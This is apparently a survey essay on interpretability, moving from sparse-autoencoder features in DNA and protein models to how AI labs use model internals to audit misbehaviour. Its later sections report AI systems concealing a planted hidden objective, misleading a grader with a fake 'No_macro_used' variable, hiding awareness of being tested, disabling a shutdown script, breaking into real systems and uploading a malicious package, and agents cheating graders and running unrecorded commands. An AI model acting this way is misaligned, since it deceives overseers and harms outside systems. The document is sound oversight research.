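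Features in biological models can be hard to label. Claude can read twenty French passages and see what they share, but it can't do the same with twenty stretches of DNA. Researchers therefore usually compare features with databases of known biology, but this works best for features that match what biologists already know, which teach them the least.

### Known structures in Evo 2

Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, learned to predict the next base, or DNA letter, by training on 9 trillion bases from all domains of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, 2026) describes the model and the dictionary that Goodfire helped build for it.

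The dictionary is a BatchTopK autoencoder for the residual stream after layer 26 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version. It has 32,768 features, and an average of 64 are active on each base. The researchers trained it on 1 billion activations, half from bacteria and other prokaryotes and half from eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Goodfire chose this late layer because its features looked the most interesting. Goodfire guesses that a model with so few possible tokens needs few final layers to choose among them.

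To find a feature for a known structure, such as a gene, the team averaged each feature's activation inside regions that biologists had marked as that structure, subtracted its average outside them, and looked at the features with the largest differences. Without the subtraction, a feature for bacterial DNA averaging 2.0 both inside and outside genes would rank above a gene feature averaging 0.9 inside and 0.1 outside. With it, the gene feature ranks higher, with a difference of 0.8 rather than 0.

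This search found features for the parts of genes that code for proteins (exons), the stretches between them (introns) and the boundaries between the two. Other features matched helices and sheets, common shapes that proteins fold into, although Evo 2 was trained on DNA. Another was active just after mutations that garble the rest of a gene. The exon and intron features also worked on a woolly mammoth gene. This was a fairly easy test of generalisation, because Evo 2 had trained on the African elephant's genome and the researchers took the mammoth's exon positions from the corresponding elephant gene.

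The most studied feature in Evo 2, number 19,746, is active on prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome, and on CRISPR spacers, the fragments of viral DNA that bacteria keep as part of their immune system. The feature stayed active when the researchers scrambled the spacers. They conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses instead of having memorised viral sequences. But the scrambled spacers contained no viral DNA, so the result also shows that the feature can respond to the surrounding DNA alone, which would be a false alarm in a virus detector.

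### How researchers measure a match

The standard score for a match is F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A feature can be much narrower than the structure it marks, which makes ordinary recall misleading. In *InterPLM*, a Stanford study of protein models, Simon and Zou (2024) give the example of a feature that is active on two particular amino acids in a region hundreds of amino acids long. It was active on both in all 45 test proteins and nowhere else, so its precision is 1, but its recall is only 0.011 and its F1 is about 0.02. They therefore calculate recall by region, counting a region as found if the feature is active anywhere in it, which raises both recall and F1 to 1.

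Goodfire used this domain-adjusted F1 to compare Evo 2's features with known biology. This metric is useful for testing whether a feature is related to a structure, but it is too lenient for testing whether the feature shows where the structure begins and ends. A feature that activates on only one in a thousand of the structure's bases can get a perfect score.

### Evo 2's features against simpler methods

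The Evo 2 dictionary is public, so outsiders have tested it. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US National Library of Medicine and three universities, evaluated the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It scored each method by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

The feature scored 0.636. A small neural network trained on Evo 2's activations with labelled examples scored 0.680, and geNomad, the best conventional tool, scored 0.11 higher than the network. ProkBERT-mini, a DNA model with 110 million parameters, scored 0.658 after finetuning. In some genomes the feature marked prophages cleanly, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places.

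Coming this close to a trained classifier is a good result for a single feature from a dictionary trained without labels. But the Evo 2 team needed labels to find the feature. They picked it out of 32,768 by using prophage locations from geNomad, the tool that then outperformed it.

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML in 2026, reported that Evo 2 features were more interpretable than the model's raw embeddings on 42 of 55 tests with human genome annotations. Of those 42, 26 had an F1 above 0.7. Raw embeddings are probably a weak baseline, since they are not neurons.

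When labels are plentiful, Goodfire itself uses a probe instead of a feature dictionary. It describes its tool for predicting whether a genetic variant causes disease as a lightweight classifier trained on Evo 2's embeddings.

### Dictionaries for protein models

Simon and Zou trained dictionaries on all six layers of the smallest version of ESM-2, a protein model with 8 million parameters. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that experts have annotated. In the best layer, 2,548 of 10,420 features matched a concept with an F1 above 0.5, and the features covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the model's own neurons in a layer matched, covering 15 concepts.

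The comparison overstates the dictionary's advantage. The "neurons" here are the 320 numbers in each layer's output, not the hidden units of its MLP. Arora and colleagues found that the same substitution had made neurons in language models look much worse than they were. The dictionary also had over 30 times as many candidates for a match. As a share of candidates, 24% of features matched, compared with 14% of "neurons". The dictionary's wider range of concepts is a more convincing advantage.

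As a control, Simon and Zou also shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new dictionaries on the result. They found no features for the Swiss-Prot concepts, though hundreds matched single types of amino acid. The original matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned. This control doesn't show that the dictionary had to be fully trained. Testing that would require partly random dictionaries on the intact model, which Korznikov and colleagues used for language models.

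In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared linear probes on features with probes on the raw activations. They used a version of ESM-2 with 650 million parameters and four tasks, including predicting where in the cell a protein ends up and how much heat it can withstand. They kept similar proteins from appearing in both the training and test sets. The probes on features did about as well as those on the raw activations, and better in most layers at predicting local folding. Features usually do worse than this on language tasks. The difference may be partly because the dictionary has many features for local folding, and the probes could also use the whole dictionary instead of a handful of features.

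Features are useful here because a biologist can see which ones a prediction relies on. Adams and colleagues found that some match known causes of heat resistance, and they offer the unexplained ones as hypotheses. Some of these hypotheses could be misleading because many features are active mainly on one family of proteins. Such a feature might predict heat resistance only because that family is common in a heat-loving species.

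*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a dictionary for the protein model ESMC-6B, with activations already computed for 6.8 billion proteins, so researchers can now run such searches on a very large scale. The features mostly represent familiar biology, though. MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* reports that the features in another study mostly stood for protein families and certain functions. Gujral, an author of that study, expects people to learn new biology from opening up models "when the models get a lot more powerful".

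### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

The best-known candidate for a new finding comes from Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026 with the neuroscience company Prima Mente. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease. Prima Mente trained its 7-billion-parameter model, Pleiades, on human DNA sequences and methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active.

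Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente trained a classifier on Pleiades' representations of these fragments to detect Alzheimer's. The data came from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. The company didn't know which properties of the fragments the classifier relied on. Goodfire writes that it needed to narrow down the possible signals before testing any in the laboratory.

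Goodfire's researchers first trained probes for properties they had chosen in advance. The probes showed that Pleiades' last layer represented a DNA fragment's methylation and length accurately, and its position in the genome less well. The classifier could therefore use this information, but the probes didn't show whether it did.

The team then trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The team had expected methylation to dominate because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

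Next they plotted the representations and found that the fragments lay along a U-shaped curve in order of length. Some points on the curve stood out, including 167 base pairs, which is about the length of DNA wrapped around one of the spools that cells store it on, plus the linking piece.

Finally, the researchers tested the idea without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They repeatedly resampled the 81 people and kept the 11 measurements that were selected at least 90% of the time. They then used a logistic regression on these 11 to try to identify Alzheimer's in 25 people from a separate group, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. They also built similar classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came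 from.

| Information used | AUROC in the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The fragment-length signal held up in the separate group, since even the bottom of its interval is above 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. But with only 25 people, the intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be better than methylation. The final classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, which suggests that it doesn't simply detect any brain disease.

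### What found the signal

The sparse autoencoder was one of several steps. A probe had already shown that Pleiades represented length, and the researchers could make sense of the features only by comparing them with length, which they knew how to measure. The autoencoder's features and the gradients together pointed to length as the signal that mattered most to the classifier. The logistic regression provided the evidence that length helps to identify patients.

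A simpler method might have worked as well. The researchers could have removed the length probe's direction from the activations, then the methylation probe's, and compared how much worse the classifier got. Goodfire reports no such comparison, so it is unclear whether the dictionary was necessary. The need for it would have been clearer if the nine features had matched nothing on the researchers' list.

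Goodfire's post describes the contribution of the Alzheimer's study as "hypothesis triage", a way of choosing which ideas to test first, and the study supports that description well. The post also presents the study as an early proof of concept. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to detect tumours, so only the application to Alzheimer's is new. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page is therefore premature in calling the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

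### From a candidate to a discovery

A feature that matches a known structure can show that the dictionary works, but biologists learn nothing new about the structure from it. When a feature matches nothing known, it could be a discovery, a fault in the dictionary or an accident of the data. For example, the DNA models that Lindsey and colleagues tested flagged 305 regions that were missing from the published list of prophages. When the researchers examined these regions by hand, 22 were likely prophages and another 92 were possible ones. The other 191 had only weak evidence or were probably something else, often another kind of mobile DNA.

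Researchers have less reason to trust a feature if they judge it on the same data they used to find it. If they search 32,768 features for one that separates two groups of genomes, some will do so by chance. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) relied mainly on labelled probes, and describes its Evo 2 features only as candidate associations because it selected and displayed them on the same data.

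A study to confirm the Alzheimer's result would use a larger and more varied group of people and fix the 11 measurements and the decision threshold in advance. Laboratory staff would process every blood sample in the same way without knowing who was ill. If patients' samples had waited longer before processing, their DNA might have broken down differently for reasons unrelated to the disease. Goodfire ranked the measurements within each person, which removes differences that affect all regions equally but not those that affect only some. Validation in larger groups is under way. Even a reliable test wouldn't explain why the DNA fragments differ. That would take separate experiments on the cells that release them.

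The most direct way to test a feature in a DNA or protein model is to change the sequence where the feature is active and measure the effect in living cells. Changing the same number of letters nearby would provide a control. If the feature marks a real on-switch for a gene, only the first change should reduce the gene's activity.

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied two models trained on which genes are active in individual cells. He removed features one at a time and recorded how later features changed. About 53% of the connections he found between features made biological sense. But when he compared the results with experiments in which biologists had turned down real genes, the predicted direction of the effect was right only 56.4% of the time. He concludes that the models represent which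 genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control which.

### Why this says little about misbehaviour

Searching a language model for misbehaviour is harder than finding biological features in a scientific model. Biologists can check a feature against databases with thousands of annotated proteins, and then in a laboratory, but nobody has a comparable record of when a commercial language model was being deceptive. Exons and helices, like the phone numbers in Rakuten's messages, are also common and occur at definite positions, while deception may be rare and spread over a whole conversation. A language model may also behave better when it recognises a safety test, which isn't a problem with DNA models.

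Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features in Simon and Zou's dictionaries. A biologist can still make a discovery with one good feature, but an auditor who wants to rule out deception can't ignore the unlabeled features, because the relevant one might be among them.

Moving from identifying what a model represents to identifying what a classifier uses is the part of this work that transfers best to language models. Suppose a company has a fraud monitor, and probes show that the model's activations contain information about both criminal intent and message length. If attribution then showed that the monitor relied mostly on length, engineers could test this by shortening fraudulent messages without changing their meaning. They would need only the messages and the monitor's scores, not a database of deception.

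## What have the AI labs learned about misbehaviour from model internals?

There is no database of deception, so Anthropic trained a model with a fault it knew about and asked other people to find the fault. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes this auditing game, an early test of whether a dictionary helps people who don't know what they are looking for.

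### The auditing game

The fault was a kind of flattery aimed at reward models, which score a model's replies during training. The researchers first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that these ranged from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model was exploiting what it believed about reward models, not just notice odd behaviour such as putting chocolate in an omelette recipe.

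Four teams had three days each. The three with the model's weights and training data all succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to trick the model into revealing itself, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so the game shows that access matters but not how much the sparse autoencoders helped.

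A later study led by Bricken gave the same task to AI agents. The agents could succeed with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, including the made-up documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the dictionary may have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text. In this game, auditors got a hypothesis from the features and proved it with the documents. Someone auditing a commercial model wouldn't know which documents the dictionary's training data had to include.

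### A "toxic persona" at OpenAI

Researchers outside OpenAI had found that finetuning GPT-4o on insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an unintended effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, published in June 2025 by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, investigated what had changed inside such models.

They ran GPT-4o on the same prompts before and after finetuning and looked for the features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered with these features to see which affected the model's behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect was one they called the "toxic persona", which in ordinary text was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original model give malicious answers, and turning it down made the finetuned models give fewer.

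The feature suggested that finetuning had made the model imitate a type of character, and steering gave causal evidence for this explanation. Steering with the difference between the two models' average activations might have worked as well, but that difference wouldn't have come with passages of text that hinted at a character. Further finetuning on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour, without any need for features.

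When researchers compare two models, the features that change most may have little to do with the bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (December 2025) therefore compares good and bad replies from a single model. The researchers used gradients to estimate how much each feature had contributed to each reply, then ranked the features by the difference between bad and good replies. They tested the top features by steering. The same feature, associated with provocative language, was the top feature in two separate cases, one involving harmful health advice and the other too much agreement with users' beliefs.

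### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests fell to 0%. Nanda (2025) recounts in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one.

Anthropic's system card, the report published with the model, describes how researchers compared features from different points in training. The features that grew most on the safety tests included some for fake or suspicious content. The researchers also made steering directions by contrasting prompts about tests with ordinary prompts. When they subtracted an evaluation-awareness direction from the model's activations, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

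The features helped reveal a change during training, and steering partly repaired the test. Nanda notes that features did not beat simple steering here. The 8% may not be the rate in ordinary use, because subtracting a direction can have side effects.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing is a way to find out how a model arrived at a particular output. Researchers replace the model's MLPs with transcoders and calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. They draw the strongest contributions as an attribution graph, then change some of the features in the original model to check the graph's predictions. In 2025, Anthropic researchers did this for a poem by Claude 3.5 Haiku whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit", a possible rhyme, were active at the end of that line, before the model began the next. Each attribution graph covers only one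 prompt and takes training to interpret.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns to write

When Anthropic announced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026, it wrote that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". An NLA produces a paragraph of text instead of a list of features. Its two language models are both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

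Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks for a description and contains one special token. They replaced that token's list of numbers with the activation. An untrained verbalizer responds with nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input, so they had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They then finetuned the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this training, the pair usually explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

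The main training uses reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation *h*, and each description *z* earns a reward based on

reward = −||h − AR(z)||²

where AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from *z*. Suppose *h* is (0.6, 0.8). A description that leads to (0.8, 0.6) has an error of 0.08, while one that leads to (1, 0) has an error of 0.80, so training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first. The reconstructor learns at the same time to rebuild activations from the descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its original way of writing. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

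This reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The two models could have developed a private code, for example by using the order of the paragraphs to carry information. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

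### What NLAs found in Claude

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts with replies in different languages, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it and hardly mentioned any others.

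This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched for such data and found it, which confirmed the hypothesis they had drawn from the NLA and showed the developers what to correct.

In another case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied on that. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, which the researchers took as a sign that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph provided a feature-based check on this explanation and supported it. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active since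 the model had read the question, outweighed one for numbers ending in 92 from the tool's output.

NLAs also revealed reasoning about grading during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The model did not mention a grader in anything it wrote, but the NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead one.

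To test whether such descriptions capture something that affects behaviour, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number after telling it in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Steering with the difference between the two rebuilt activations produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction. This is good causal evidence for one description in an artificial setting, but the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

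### Measuring what a model doesn't say about tests

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's output described the scenario as seeming "designed to manipulate me".

Researchers cannot directly verify what a model believes about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measurements changed when the model had more or less reason to suspect a test. For each transcript, they took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's replies and had a language model look for references to being tested. They counted the transcript as "aware" if any description contained such a reference.

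This measure found evaluation awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and under 1% for real conversations on Claude's website. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations tried, and steering it away lowered the measure. When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

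These results show that the measure tracks evaluation awareness, but not that the 26% figure is accurate. The measure can be too high because each transcript has 50 chances of being wrongly flagged. If the language model wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would be miscounted as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model being tested openly expressed, because 50 tokens from a reply of several thousand often missed the relevant passage.

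Developers can use it to compare two versions of a test and choose the one that raises less suspicion. They could instead ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, but the model might lie, or work out the answer only when asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe might also detect unspoken awareness of being tested.

### NLAs in the auditing game

The researchers also returned to the model from the auditing game, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder at the same layer, on general text that didn't include the made-up Oxford documents. Agents with the NLA could find the hidden aim without access to the training data. The NLA also raised the success rate when agents could search all the training data. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It had features for single preferences,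 such as chocolate in recipes, but none that connected them to reward models.

This is the most direct comparison of the two tools for discovery, which had seemed the most promising use of dictionaries. But it favoured the NLA in some ways. The NLA began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained knowledge from the Oxford documents. An auditor with access to a real model's weights can also start an NLA from a copy, but the NLA's output may have come partly from what the model had learned and not only from the activations. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA at a later layer included specific preferences but didn't refer to reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

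A simple search also worked well. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the Oxford documents, often found them almost immediately by looking up "reward model", and the NLA added nothing in that setting. The NLA mostly helped agents see what the odd behaviours had in common, and didn't significantly increase the number they found.

### The danger of a fluent explanation

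Reading more examples often exposes a false feature label, but a false sentence from an NLA can be harder to catch because it is specific and fits its context. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training.

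Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the claims in NLA descriptions against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for testing individual claims.

The researchers could check these patterns only for claims about the text. Claims about a model's intentions matter more for safety, but there is no text to check them against. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so if an activation indicates a hacking task and a forbidden action, it might infer that the model is making excuses even if the activation doesn't represent that. It could make the same inference at each token, so repetition wouldn't expose the error. The descriptions generally agreed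 with the active features of a sparse autoencoder, which offers some protection, but features tend to represent broader concepts than the claims that need checking.

NLAs also take a lot of compute to train and run. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Agents often produce far longer transcripts, and a linear probe can still read every token of those. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning used to train the NLA took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, not counting the other training.

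### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) gives a list of words instead of a paragraph, which leaves it less room to invent things. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how Anthropic's researchers built it. A small change to the residual stream at one layer changes the stream at the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of how strongly each number in the first affects each number in the second. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts and all pairs of earlier and later tokens:

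J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by J and then apply the step the model normally uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. For example, if Jh is (2, 1), and the score for "fake" depends only on the first number and the score for "real" only on the second, then "fake" ranks higher. The method doesn't require labelled examples or a trained dictionary.

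When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the reply. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that weren't explicit in the model's output. It sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional" when the model was being tested. Removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had concealed, so they affected what it did.

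The researchers also tried the lens on two models trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to seek high scores from reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code. These readings suggest useful hypotheses, but a single word can be ambiguous. "Fake" might refer to a suspicious test, a forged banknote in a story or a bug in a program.

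The lens covers only concepts that match a single token, although extensions can handle some phrases, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. The researchers also found that the lens misses most of what a model represents. When they suppressed the part that the lens does read, the model could still write fluently and do much automatic processing, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The lens is therefore best suited to detecting deliberate planning and may miss misbehaviour that has become automatic.

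### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of incidents in which four of its models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and investigators wanted to know whether it believed this.

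Researchers used NLAs and a simpler tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the template lens found activations associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in similar text. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The surrounding text expressed no doubt.

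Anthropic calls these results "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. That seems right, since NLA descriptions can contain made-up details and the difference between 8.2% and 11.6% is small. In a further analysis, the NLA repeatedly described rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing", for 4% of the model's reassuring answers to investigators. But in those answers the model was arguing that it was in a simulation, so the NLA may just have been describing the text.

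Experiments on the model's behaviour provided stronger evidence. When investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output by itself, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions. Investigators also replayed parts of the transcript with added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might be real, but was no less likely to continue. It abandoned its original way of uploading the package only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet.

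These experiments, which needed no access to activations, support Anthropic's conclusion that the model's reasoning was biased and its conduct reckless. Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them, but it warns that neither is always faithful. The assessment doesn't list sparse autoencoders among its main tools. Anthropic also agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation, including permission for staff to share confidential information.

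One finding supports reading activations. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims about a simulation misled them too. A probe can't follow an argument, so it can't be misled in the same way, but Anthropic reports no test of whether a probe would have flagged the incident.

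### The Hugging Face attack

Outside investigators of OpenAI's most serious incident had no model internals to examine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July attack in which about 700 AI agents tried to break into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

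The investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Without the weights, nobody can recompute the activations, so the investigators could neither apply an NLA nor replay the agents' decisions under different conditions, as Anthropic had done.

The written evidence still showed that many agents had impossible tasks and openly discussed ways to cheat the system they thought would grade them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grading system worked. Reading activations would have added little on these points because the agents wrote down so much of their planning.

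But text alone has weaknesses. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents ran a different command from the one recorded. METR found only small tests of this trick but couldn't rule out better-hidden uses. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. The model tended to adopt the agents' point of view uncritically, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied.

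According to The Decoder, METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data. Investigators with a working copy of the model could also read its activations, if they were given access to its internals and not just allowed to send it prompts. Goodfire's work at OpenAI may be a first example of such access, though mainly for OpenAI's benefit.

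### Two labs change their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its "pragmatic" turn in December 2025. Nanda describes three parts: working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choosing those where the team has an advantage, and measuring progress on concrete tasks. These tasks stand in for goals that researchers can't yet test directly. One example is the auditing game, which tests whether people can find a hidden objective.

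The team reached this view partly by reviewing its own work on dictionaries. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately dictionaries rebuilt activations at a given sparsity, but couldn't say what level of accuracy would make them useful. It learned more from trying to use features, including in the probing experiments that led it to deprioritise dictionaries. The team still considers them good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but prefers simpler methods when researchers already know what they want to study.

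*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with prompts, probes, steering and the model's written reasoning, and trying complex methods only if these fail. In an example from the team's own research, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They ended the investigation without examining any activations.

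Anthropic's team updated its priorities a year later, on December 3, 2026. Lindsey argues for looking inside models partly because their written reasoning is becoming less informative, a reason that was weaker in 2025. The Gemini investigation might have failed if the model had resolved the conflict without writing anything down. If written reasoning keeps becoming less informative, researchers will have to use tools such as NLAs, the J-lens and neuron-based audits to find out some of what they now learn by reading it.

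Anthropic continues to work on dictionaries. Its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 still describes them as valuable and includes a study of "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoders from its fellowship programme.

### The case for aiming at full decomposition

Wiblin introduces an interview with Nanda by writing that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead", because Nanda no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. But there are good reasons for some researchers to keep trying to break a model down completely into parts they understand.

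An NLA or a J-lens can reveal a bad intention but can't show that there isn't one. If an auditor reads 50 descriptions and finds no sign of deception, the model may have been honest, or the deception may have been at another token, at another layer or in a form the tool doesn't translate. A complete account of how the model produced its answer would make deception much harder to miss.

NLAs may also miss information that a model can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor that researchers might detect by examining the mechanism, even though the model can't state its trigger. NLAs also don't show which part of an activation led to a description, or what algorithm the model is using. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour without damaging others may need to know both.

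Judging every method by its results on current tasks is also risky, because a new approach will often perform worse than a well-tuned probe at first, and scientists have rarely been able to predict which basic research would be useful. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to continue with it. But the team argues that too many already prefer such work, and that advanced AI may arrive before it produces useful results.

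Anyone who pursues full decomposition still has to show progress along the way, which has been hard to do with dictionaries. A version of the auditing game could be a fairer test. Researchers could plant a backdoor that the model can't describe, then give one team NLAs, probes and the J-lens, and another team a detailed decomposition of the model's mechanisms. If the second team found the trigger more often in the same time, that would be direct evidence that the extra understanding is worth the effort.

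## Can features be used to train models safely?

Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's replies in Russian to faulty training data, but only after the model had learned from it. Goodfire wants developers to see what a model is about to learn and choose which parts to keep, an approach it calls intentional design. Critics fear this will spoil the tools people need to check the finished model.

### Choosing what a model learns

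Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives a toy example in which the training text consists of simple maths problems solved in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on enough of this text gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate all the time. In ordinary training, a developer who wants only the improvement in maths has to change the data.

A sparse autoencoder can show both lessons in advance. Goodfire uses a version of the attribution method from its chat window, with g now the gradient of the training loss. It combines g with a feature's direction d as before, multiplies the result by the feature's activation h, and averages over the text:

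effect = mean of h (g · d)

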